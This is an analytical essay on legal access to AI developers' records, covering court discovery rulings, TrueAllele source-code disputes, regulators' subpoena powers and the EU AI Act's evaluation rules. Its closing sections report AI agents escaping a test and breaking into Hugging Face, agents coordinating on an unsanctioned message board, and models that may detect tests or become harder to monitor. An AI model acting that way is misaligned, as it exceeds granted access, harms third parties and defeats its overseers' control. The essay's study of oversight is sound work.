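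Plaintiffs have generally not learned who wrote the prompts. The music publishers asked for the names and email addresses of Claude users. Judge van Keulen let Anthropic replace outside users' details with codes, as long as it kept a key and the publishers could see which prompts came from the same person. Anthropic still had to identify its own employees and any prompts it knew came from the publishers, so that neither side could mistake a lawyer's test for ordinary use.

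### When the requester's own tests become evidence

An outsider who tests a model before suing may later have to disclose failed attempts. The music publishers produced nearly 5,000 prompts and answers they had relied on. Anthropic also wanted the ones they hadn't relied on, because copied lyrics would be weaker evidence if getting them had taken hundreds of failed attempts. In May 2025 Judge van Keulen refused, treating the prompts as the work product of the publishers' lawyers and saying Anthropic's request was too broad at that stage.

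That changed after the publishers made further claims about their investigation. In a December 2025 ruling quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025), she ordered them to produce every prompt and output from the testing their investigators and client witnesses had done since filing suit, including the failures, and to tell Anthropic the total number of prompts from before the suit. This seems fair, because ten successes in 20 attempts are much stronger evidence of ordinary behavior than ten in 20,000, and a developer can't show that successes were rare without the total. An outsider should therefore record every test from the beginning and expect the developer to see the results.

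### Evaluation records

Outsiders have had much less success getting a developer's own tests. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs asked for the data Workday used to check its models for bias. Cen and colleagues report that Workday called its Candidate Skills Match tool "an algorithm, not a model" and said it therefore had no evaluation data. The plaintiffs pointed to Workday's own fact sheet, in which the company said it had tested the tool statistically for bias. In the May 2025 order, Judge Beeler wrote only that Workday represents that "no such data exists" and that the court accepts this.

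A judge can't order a company to produce something that doesn't exist, but she can check whether it exists. In *Kadrey*, Judge Hixson gave Meta seven days to declare formally whether it had used certain data for a particular purpose. A similar declaration from a Workday engineer, listing every test of the tool under any name, would have taken little effort and made the answer less likely to depend on the meaning of "model." Cen and colleagues warn that if courts simply accept that no tests exist, vendors will have a reason not to test for bias.

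In May 2026, Judge Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected some bias-testing data held by Workday. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its testing in a fact sheet, but Maatman and colleagues report that she held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough. Under this ruling, a company can tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people who say the product discriminated against them. If the company used those results to defend itself in court, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger argument for seeing them.

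In 2025 Workday also said it no longer had access to the limited dataset its lawyers had used in an audit. It instead offered the plaintiffs the training data for a model that represents skills. Cen and colleagues point out that this is a poor substitute. Training data shows what the software learned from, but plaintiffs claiming disparate impact need to show who applied, how the software scored them and who advanced.

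Cen and colleagues' table lists 13 disputes or groups of disputes. Challengers in three of them asked for records of bias tests, and none got them. Workday withheld its records, State Farm had not answered, and an Idaho agency had never tested its formula for setting disability budgets. No one in any of the 13 asked for a developer's tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Source code and model weights

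Elon Musk's companies X and xAI, which compete with OpenAI, had less success than the newspapers when they asked for OpenAI's source code. They claim that Apple and OpenAI unlawfully kept xAI's chatbot, Grok, from being built into the iPhone the way ChatGPT is. They wanted the code to rebut any argument that adding Grok was technically infeasible. OpenAI had already produced documents on how other software connects to its models. It also offered to agree that neither side would use the code as evidence, or that it would not raise a feasibility defense based on the code.

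Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused the request in January 2026. He couldn't see how the code would show that Apple had shut Grok out. Even if the code were relevant, he said, a party seeking such sensitive material must first show that it tried to get the information by other means, and X and xAI had not. This was a demanding requirement in a court that officially puts the burden on the objecting party. The requirement makes sense for a competitor with other sources, but it would be hard on a plaintiff with no other way to find out how a system works.

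No order in these rulings or in Cen and colleagues' 13 entries requires an AI developer to hand over a large model's weights or let an outsider inspect them. The closest example is the Idaho case, in which the state produced the weights in its budget formula. The formula was a simple statistical model, so releasing its weights carried none of the danger of releasing a powerful AI system. An order for a large model's weights may still exist, since rulings on access are often hard to find in poorly indexed court dockets, as Cen and colleagues note.

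Copyright plaintiffs have had little reason to ask, since training data and logs answer their questions more directly.

### Records held by other companies

A company that is not part of a lawsuit gets more protection. When the *Tremblay* plaintiffs asked Microsoft for internal documents about its dealings with OpenAI, *Order re Microsoft discovery* (Illman, 2025) required them to show a substantial need because they wanted confidential business records from a company outside the case. Illman applied the same requirement to the news agency Reuters, which had even less connection to the dispute.

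In August 2026, authors and publishers in three suits against Meta subpoenaed two of its competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, for the identity and settings of every BitTorrent program the companies had used since 2019. Meta had argued that uploading pirated books was an inherent part of using BitTorrent, but if a competitor had turned uploading off, Meta could have done so too. The plaintiffs offered to drop the demand if the companies would explain how they had acquired the books and whether they had tried to prevent uploading, but the companies declined.

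Judge Hixson refused to compel them that September. Van der Sar reports that the judge asked why the plaintiffs' expert couldn't test the BitTorrent programs directly. The plaintiffs had also asked how well the two companies' models write literature and how the companies had tried to license books. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that he found no proven link between other companies' models and Meta's defense. He also considered the licensing evidence irrelevant under an earlier ruling in *Kadrey*. The decision on BitTorrent seems sound, because anyone can download such a program and change its settings. A plaintiff who needs a record that only another company holds would have a better argument for a subpoena.

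### Who may see what a developer produces

Most of the material goes only to a small group of people. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), from the suits against OpenAI, sets three levels of protection: confidential, attorneys' eyes only, and source code. A party can mark extremely sensitive material attorneys' eyes only if disclosing it would create a substantial risk of serious harm that nothing less restrictive could prevent.

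Developers can overuse these labels. Anthropic marked all 9,418 Claude records it had produced by then as attorneys' eyes only, along with usage statistics and two training datasets. When the publishers objected, Judge van Keulen allowed the stricter label for the datasets and the most detailed statistics, but moved the records and other statistics down to confidential. Lawyers can search a dataset for exact text without their clients' help, but the stricter label prevents a songwriter from checking it for reworded lyrics that she might recognize and a search would miss.

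Plaintiffs also need experts, and a developer may object that an expert works for a competitor. OpenAI tried to withhold documents from an expert connected with a small Chilean company that works on language bias in AI. A magistrate judge called OpenAI's definition of a competitor "wildly overbroad" because it would cover anyone in the field, according to Law360's *Magistrate Judge: OpenAI's Definition Of Competitor "Wildly Overbroad"* (2025). If OpenAI had won, few people who understand these systems could have examined its records.

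### What the rulings suggest

Courts have usually based the decision to grant access more on a record's connection to the claim than on its sensitivity, which has mainly affected the conditions of access. The newspapers could inspect ChatGPT's source code in a secure room, while X and xAI got none of OpenAI's code because the judge saw no link to their claims about the iPhone. Developers have had more success withholding records by arguing privilege or lack of control over the data than by claiming trade secrecy. Workday succeeded with both privilege and lack of control.

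Plaintiffs have also supported many of their later requests with evidence from earlier discovery. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs used a deposition and a hyperlink in a document Meta had produced, neither of which they had when they sued. Because each disclosure can justify the next, a plaintiff who loses on a motion to dismiss loses both the first set of documents and the later ones it could have helped them obtain.

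These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often requests for developers' records succeed. Judges rule only on requests that the parties can't settle themselves, so a count of rulings would miss much of what developers hand over voluntarily. Large productions also attract more attention than routine refusals. In January 2026, between the two big orders for ChatGPT logs, a magistrate judge rejected most of the plaintiffs' requests to expand discovery against OpenAI, which Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* covers in a single sentence. The plaintiffs who won the most data were largely newspapers, film studios, music publishers and groups of authors, which could afford lawyers to argue over margins of error and cloud storage.

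## When courts compel source code behind forensic and government software

Disputes over the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele are much easier to compare with one another than rulings in lawsuits against AI developers, where the plaintiffs want different records to prove different claims. For more than ten years, criminal defendants have asked for the program's source code to challenge the evidence against them, and its maker, Cybergenetics, has resisted.

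A trace of DNA on a gun often mixes material from several people, in amounts too small for ordinary analysis. The program TrueAllele uses simulations to work out who could have contributed. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that the program had been used in more than 850 criminal cases and that government crime labs running it couldn't see its code.

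### The 24 requests

Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which the two sides disputed access to TrueAllele's source code. Judges refused to order disclosure in 21 and ordered it in three. The survey groups the cases by the standard each court uses to decide whether to admit new scientific evidence. Under *Frye*, courts ask whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Under *Daubert*, they also ask whether anyone can test it and how often it errs, so *Daubert* courts might seem more likely to order disclosure.

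| Standard | Refused | Granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Frye*, state courts | 12 | 1 (*Pickett*, New Jersey) |
| *Harper*, Georgia's rule, similar to *Frye* | 4 | 0 |
| *Spencer*, Virginia's hybrid rule | 2 | 1 (*Watson*) |
| *Daubert*, state courts | 3 | 0 |
| *Daubert*, federal courts | 0 | 1 (*Ellis*) |
| Total | 21 | 3 |

The numbers are too small to support Cen and colleagues' conclusion that the admissibility standard makes little difference. *Daubert* courts granted one of four requests, while courts using *Frye* or Georgia's similar rule granted one of 17. If the standard had no effect, a *Daubert* court would still have made at least one of the two grants about 35% of the time, so the figures fit both no effect and a large one. *State v. Simmer* is better evidence for their view. The Nebraska Supreme Court, applying *Daubert*, declined to require independent testing of the code,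 even though testability is one of the *Daubert* factors.

The survey also seems to leave out a refusal. It lists none from federal courts, but National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026) describes *United States v. Anderson*, in which a federal trial court and then an appeals court rejected a request for the code. Adding *Anderson* would bring the total to 22 refusals in 25 cases.

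The judges also relied on one another's decisions. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania court held that scientists can validate a program without seeing its code, and cited two studies that the program's creator, Mark Perlin, had co-written. Later courts cited *Foley*, and other courts cited those later decisions, so the 21 refusals probably reflect far fewer than 21 separate examinations of the question.

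### Chubbs and Pickett

Police arrested Martell Chubbs in 2012 for a murder committed in 1977. One laboratory calculated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would match the DNA from the scene. The TrueAllele software calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce its source code and excluded the TrueAllele results when they refused. The California Court of Appeal overturned the order in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually called *Chubbs*.

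Corey Pickett was charged with murder after a shooting in Jersey City in 2017. TrueAllele linked him to a revolver and a ski mask that police found along the path he had run. The trial judge denied his request for TrueAllele's source code, but the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Both appeals courts required the defendant to show a particularized need for the code, but they disagreed about what satisfies that standard.

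The California judges thought the published method was enough. Chubbs had received patents, articles and operating manuals, and the judges weighed his lawyer's evident understanding of TrueAllele against the request. The New Jersey judges replied that a program can carry out a sound method incorrectly. A presidential science council had said in 2016 that independent groups should check such software for this problem, and nobody had done that for TrueAllele. The New Jersey argument is better because an article about a method can't reveal mistakes in the program.

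The California and New Jersey judges also disagreed about the developer's own tests. The California judges relied on Perlin's declaration and on peer-reviewed studies of the program. The New Jersey judges looked at who had conducted the studies. Cybergenetics, crime labs or both had carried out all 36 studies, and Perlin had written six of the seven that appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The version used on Pickett's evidence was newer than any the studies covered. The New Jersey judges called the earlier rulings that relied on this work a "house of cards."

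Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, explained much more fully than Chubbs's expert how he would use the code. Chubbs's expert said that access was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but did not say what he would do with it. A more detailed declaration from another expert might have helped Chubbs, but his defense submitted it too late for the appeals judges to consider. Adams wrote 24 pages and explained why he needed to run TrueAllele's code as well as read it. He had already reviewed the code of two similar programs. Pickett's defense asked for the version used in the case, along with bug reports, change logs and test records. A year earlier, the same New Jersey court had overturned an order to disclose a ballistics program's algorithms because there was "nothing concrete in the record" to support it.

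Perlin's claim that the code would be useless to the defense helped him in California but hurt him in New Jersey. He estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines. Cybergenetics had offered Pickett's expert a supervised inspection that allowed only handwritten notes and carried an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. The New Jersey judges observed that, by Perlin's own estimate, such an inspection could not be a meaningful review. They ordered disclosure under a protective order with workable terms.

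### A fault in a similar program

Pickett could also cite FST, a DNA-matching program that New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered disclosure of the code in 2016, Adams found an undocumented rule that discarded some genetic data, without notifying users, when a sum of frequencies exceeded 0.97. Validation studies had not revealed the rule, and the city later stopped using the program. The example gave the New Jersey judges reason to think that a tested program of this kind could still contain a serious hidden fault.

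Chubbs couldn't have used this example, because his appeal ended in January 2015. All three successful requests came later and, according to Cen and colleagues, cited errors that outsiders had found in comparable software. But such errors were not enough on their own. The New Jersey judges noted that many of the courts that refused to open TrueAllele did so after the problems in other programs became public. In 2018, a California appeals court also overturned an order to disclose the code of STRmix, a competing program (Justia, *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*).

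The New Jersey judges also cited errors in STRmix, but that example is weaker. They acknowledged that testing, not code review, had first detected errors in the program. According to a newspaper article they cited, the corrected likelihood ratios appeared to be the same as the originals. STRmix's makers said that some briefs in *Pickett* had described the program incorrectly (STRmix, 2021). In a later case, New Jersey prosecutors accused a defense expert of misleading the court about what code review had found.

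FST remains a good example, but people know about its hidden rule only because a judge ordered the code disclosed. The first person to challenge a new kind of program won't have a similar case to cite. If judges require such a case before ordering disclosure, they may never order the disclosure that would produce the first one.

Protective orders can cause the same problem for later requesters. Lawyers elsewhere could read about FST's faults because ProPublica, a news organization, persuaded the court to release the code. If an order forbids experts to describe what they find, later defendants can't use those findings. A judge could reduce this problem by keeping the code secret but letting experts publish a description of any fault that changes results.

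### After Pickett

Within a month, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania also ordered disclosure, under a protective order, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021). She said she found *Pickett* persuasive and noted that DNA evidence was central to the case. Ellis's lawyers had filed the *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020), in which the two software experts called the program "a black box." In the Virginia case, *Watson*, Cybergenetics asked the judge to reconsider the order to hand over its code.

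*Anderson*, decided in March 2026, will make orders to disclose source code harder to get in federal courts in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. By then, according to National Law Review, the government could cite 42 validation studies and a false-positive rate of 0.005%. Five unaffiliated programs had also produced ratios similar to TrueAllele's. The appeals court held that this independent testing was sufficient. Cybergenetics' *US v. Anderson* (2024) says that the defense had refused to test a copy of the software the company provided. If so, the refusal hurt the request, because a defendant who turns down an available test has trouble arguing that only the source code would be enough.

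Running the same data through other programs is a useful check that doesn't require source code. Cybergenetics (2022) later did this with the Chubbs data. The simplest method gave a ratio of 10,000, STRmix gave about 25 quadrillion, and TrueAllele gave 1.62 quintillion. The company chose and reported these comparisons, so an independent group should repeat them. If they are right, STRmix and TrueAllele differ by a factor of about 66, but both strongly implicate Chubbs, who pleaded no contest in 2016. Such a comparison can expose a fault in one program but can miss an assumption that all of them share.

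### Scores that governments use

People have also challenged software that governments use to make decisions about them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant who had pleaded guilty objected to his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. He wanted to know how it weighed each factor and whom it compared him with. According to Cen and colleagues, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that he could adequately challenge the score by checking the 21 facts about him that it used and reading the company's public guide. The court relied on a New York study as evidence of the program's accuracy, though it acknowledged that nobody had completed such a study in Wisconsin.

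The court gave Loomis no further access, but it required future reports to include a warning to judges that the company keeps its weighting secret and that the program had not been tested locally. The warning may make a judge more cautious, but it doesn't help a defendant find out whether his own score is wrong.

Disabled people in Idaho got much more information in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, after a state formula cut their care budgets without explanation. The state produced the formula's data and weights, along with each person's inputs and results. A publisher objected that one of the questionnaires behind the formula was copyrighted, but the judge let participants use the relevant parts in their appeals under a protective order. The state had never tested the formula for accuracy or bias, and its lawyers had advised it to stop work on testing and improving it during the lawsuit. In 2016 the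 judge ordered the state to redesign the formula and test it regularly.

Houston's teachers received partial access to EVAAS, the program their school district used to rate them by their students' test scores and to decide whom to dismiss. SAS, the software company, refused to show its code even to the district. Under a protective order, the teachers' expert got far more access than any teacher had, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The program calculated all the teachers' scores together, so checking one required data on teachers and students across the state.

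The judge declined to order SAS to disclose its trade secrets. He reasoned that if a public agency's secret algorithm denies people due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the secrets protected. The case settled in 2017, when the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. The teachers got much of what they wanted without proving that any score was wrong.

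For the Idaho and Houston plaintiffs, the secrecy was itself part of the legal violation, because the Constitution requires a government to give people a fair way to contest certain decisions. Criminal defendants asking for TrueAllele's code usually lacked this advantage. The plaintiffs had to show that they had lost something important and couldn't check why, and they could do so with their own letters and records. *Loomis* shows that the argument against secrecy can fail if a court thinks the person already has enough information.

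Michigan's unemployment agency faced a different kind of evidence, an official audit. For almost two years, its software had accused people of fraud with no human involved in the decisions. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. In one of the resulting lawsuits, the agency and its contractors objected to production, citing privacy, trade secrets and expected costs of more than $1 million, but the court ordered it anyway. No individual claimant could have measured the 93% error rate, which suggests that an official audit can add important evidence to a private lawsuit.

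### What changes for AI developers

The New Jersey judges emphasized that Pickett's liberty was at stake, which isn't true of most people suing AI developers. But Chubbs was denied the source code even though he faced a murder charge, so a threat to liberty doesn't guarantee access. The New Jersey judges also noted that courts in ordinary commercial lawsuits often require parties to disclose source code under protective orders. An author who reaches discovery against a developer may get access more easily than a murder defendant, since she generally needs to show only that a record is relevant and worth the burden of producing it.

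It also matters who owns the code. Cybergenetics was not a party to these prosecutions, but prosecutors wanted to use its results, so a judge could exclude the results if the code stayed secret, as the trial judge did in *Chubbs*. Exclusion could also work against an employer that defends a rejection with a score from someone else's AI model. It helps much less when the developer is the defendant and the plaintiff needs its records to prove her case, because excluding the developer's evidence doesn't give her the evidence she needs.

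Source code reveals much less about a language model than about a program like TrueAllele. An expert might find an undocumented rule like FST's in the filters around a chatbot, but probably couldn't learn from the code why the model gives dangerous medical advice. Records like the bug reports, change logs and test records that the New Jersey judges ordered along with the code would be more useful. The closest equivalent is a developer's evaluation records.

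The case for inspecting software also depends on whether outsiders can check its output. The New Jersey judges noted that a breathalyzer reading can be compared with a blood test, but a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. An author can compare a model's output with her book, so she may not need to see inside the model to prove that it reproduces her text. A job applicant has no such check on an unexplained score, and therefore has a stronger argument for seeing how the software produced it.

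## What regulators must show before they demand access

A rejected job applicant who wants data on other applicants has to survive a motion to dismiss and then win a dispute over discovery. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, can seek the same data once a single worker files a charge. In *McLane v. EEOC*, a woman complained about a strength test she had failed on returning from maternity leave. The agency subpoenaed information about people across the country who had taken the test, including their names and contact details, but the company refused to give the names. After the Supreme Court sent the case back to an appeals court, that court held in 2017 that the names were relevant.

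Agencies usually need less evidence than private claimants because they investigate to find out whether anyone has broken the law. Requiring a regulator to plead a plausible violation first would recreate the catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe. Judges also worry less about settlement pressure, since officials don't keep the money when a company pays to settle a weak case. And agencies generally have a legal duty to keep business secrets confidential, which a private plaintiff has only if a court imposes a protective order.

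### The test in US courts

In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), a Labor Department official subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to check whether they were obeying the federal wage law. The publishers argued that he first had to show that the law covered them. The Supreme Court disagreed because he had the power to investigate that question. His demand had to serve a lawful purpose, be relevant and not be excessive, but he did not need probable cause.

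In *Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court stated the test in the form that judges still use. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, wanted salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Court said the FTC could have the reports even if its motive was "nothing more than official curiosity."

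Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers. If the FTC demanded "all documents about safety," a judge might well find that too indefinite. But the judge would almost certainly enforce a demand for records of every test since January 2025 that checked whether the chatbot encourages self-harm in users under 18, even if nobody had complained.

The company gets a chance to object before it faces any penalty. When the FTC sends a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, the recipient has up to 20 days to ask the agency to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. The Supreme Court treated this chance to object as a constitutional requirement in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot and arrest owners who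 refused.

But the judge applies the same lenient test, so judicial review protects a company much better from an overly broad demand than from an unfounded one. Privilege is a better defense. An agency would have as much trouble as Derek Mobley's lawyers did in getting bias tests that Workday's attorneys had directed.

### Inquiries into AI companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company. Parents had already sued over their children's suicides, but the FTC did not have to prove their claims to issue the orders. Its questions covered testing before and after release, which is similar to the information private plaintiffs have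 failed to get from developers.

State attorneys general have acted on public evidence. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character Technologies over chatbots that allegedly posed as mental health tools. In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI after people used its Grok chatbot to produce sexualized images of real women and children. The images were circulating online, so officials did not need inside access to justify an investigation.

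A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets consumers complain about an AI system directly to the attorney general through an official website. The attorney general can then demand a description of the system's training data, the measures used to evaluate it and its known limitations. The complaint doesn't have to meet the plausibility standard, but the attorney general decides whether to act on it, and the law doesn't give consumers a right to sue.

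That discretion is the main weakness of this route for outsiders. The EEOC supported Mobley's legal position in a 2024 brief. In September 2025, after a change of administration, it decided to close pending charges that relied only on disparate impact, the theory behind his surviving federal claims. The EEOC kept its power to demand applicant data, but workers with such charges could no longer expect it to use that power.

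### What frontier-AI laws let officials see

Federal law gives no agency a general power to inspect advanced AI models. A 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law meant for military supplies, to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Agencies such as the FTC can still demand records within their own fields. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that two senators introduced on September 24, 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

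California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies on reporting rather than inspection. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law gives officials no power to run a model, read its code or examine the tests behind a summary, although the attorney general can use general subpoena powers to investigate suspected violations.

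California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident also limits what the state learns. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that a break-in at another company during a test met neither condition.

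Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act mostly gives officials what developers write about their models rather than access to the models. The act takes effect in January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

### Requests, alerts and evaluations under the EU AI Act

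The EU AI Act goes much further. It gives the European Commission, acting mostly through its AI Office, several powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

| Power | What it requires | What it can open or do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request (Article 91) | A need for the information to assess compliance | Documents and written answers |
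| Scientific panel alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk | Prompts the Commission to consider using its powers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | The model itself |
| Interim measure | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of a violation | A temporary block on offering the model |

An information request needs no suspicion. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible for their answers.

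The second power belongs to a panel of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can alert the AI Office if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also requires a majority of members to support the alert, which means 31 votes if the panel is full. The panel can also ask the Commission to send an information request. The member leading the task must make this request, with the support of at least a third of the panel. The AI Office can refuse if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

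Outsiders can try to reach the panel through a hearing. If at least three members want a hearing to gather evidence, the chair may ask for one, and a researcher who had reproduced a dangerous failure could present it there. Such a researcher should be able to meet the "reason to suspect" standard, since the panel doesn't need proof of harm or of a violation. The Act also lets anyone complain to the AI Office, which has launched a complaint tool and a separate one for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own complaint channel, and if the Commission opens a case after one of their complaints, it must hear them before closing the case.

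The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. The Commission can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks. An alert from the panel is an especially good reason to investigate, but the Commission can start without one. Before any evaluation, the AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states, and any request for access must give reasons.

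Under the first ground, a developer's poor answers can justify deeper access. In US lawsuits, vague answers often leave the requesting party unable to learn more, as when Workday said it had no evaluation data and the judge accepted this. Under Article 92, the Commission could treat a similar answer as insufficient and test the model. Developers therefore have a good reason to answer the first request fully if they want to keep evaluators away from their systems.

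### How far an evaluation can reach

The Act mentions access through a programming interface and "source code" but specifies little else that the European Commission can demand. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills this gap. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Under the regulation, access can include the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can also include every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. An evaluator with this access could fine-tune the model or switch off its safeguards, which would answer many of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box audits.

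The Commission's decision must specify the means of access, the components and the deadline, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation." To test whether a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, evaluators could begin with ordinary prompts. They would have a better argument for access to the weights if they suspected that the model behaved well only because it had detected a test.

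The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test prompts might train the model to pass them, or work out what the Commission suspected. But security teams also use logs to detect intruders. If someone used an evaluator's stolen password during an unlogged session, the developer might never find out what they took. A log that only an independent third party could open would address both concerns, although the regulation doesn't mention one.

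The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, but it must first consider their security arrangements and any contracts they have had with the developer or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The standard is presumably this strict to stop developers from vetoing critics.

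None of this requires evidence that the developer broke the law. The Commission needs such evidence only when it wants to act before opening formal proceedings, for example by temporarily keeping a model off the market. It must then show an urgent risk of serious damage and make a prima facie finding of a violation, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination. The Commission therefore has to show more to keep a model off the market for a few weeks than to see its weights, even though leaked weights could do permanent damage.

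A Commission decision also binds the developer unless an EU court suspends or annuls it, whereas an FTC demand normally has no force until a judge enforces it. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, which *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives as the maximum for violations.

### The first requests

The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests to August 24. They were titled "Simple request for information," and developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their safety duties.

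Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked about copyright at more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, so an author could point out a missing one without knowing how the company trained its model.

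If a company ignores a simple request, the Commission can send a second one and can fine the company for not answering it. This process is slow, but it builds the record the Commission needs to claim that the information it has is insufficient.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a trigger

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. These incidents gave outsiders a specific reason to ask for records, and several did, in different ways.

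In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR has no legal power to demand records, so it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Sending prompts to a public chatbot could not have shown anyone how the agents coordinated.

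Voluntary access was fast in this case, but a developer can refuse it or limit what an investigator sees. The developer may also become less willing to cooperate if the findings help someone sue.

The European Commission also began with voluntary cooperation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews, both companies handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the demand on October 9. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their safety practices. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) adds that the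 Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter. There is no public sign that the Commission has demanded either company's source code or weights. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, urge the EU to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines.

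California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). By then OpenAI had admitted the break-in and METR had described it in detail, so the state could allege specific facts that few private plaintiffs would have had a year earlier. If the claims survive, the state can use discovery to ask what OpenAI knew about the risk beforehand, which is less likely to be clear from the public accounts.

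An incident is a good trigger for demanding access because, although a well-run developer may have one, a careless developer is much more likely to. But officials must first hear about it. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI also failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

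### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

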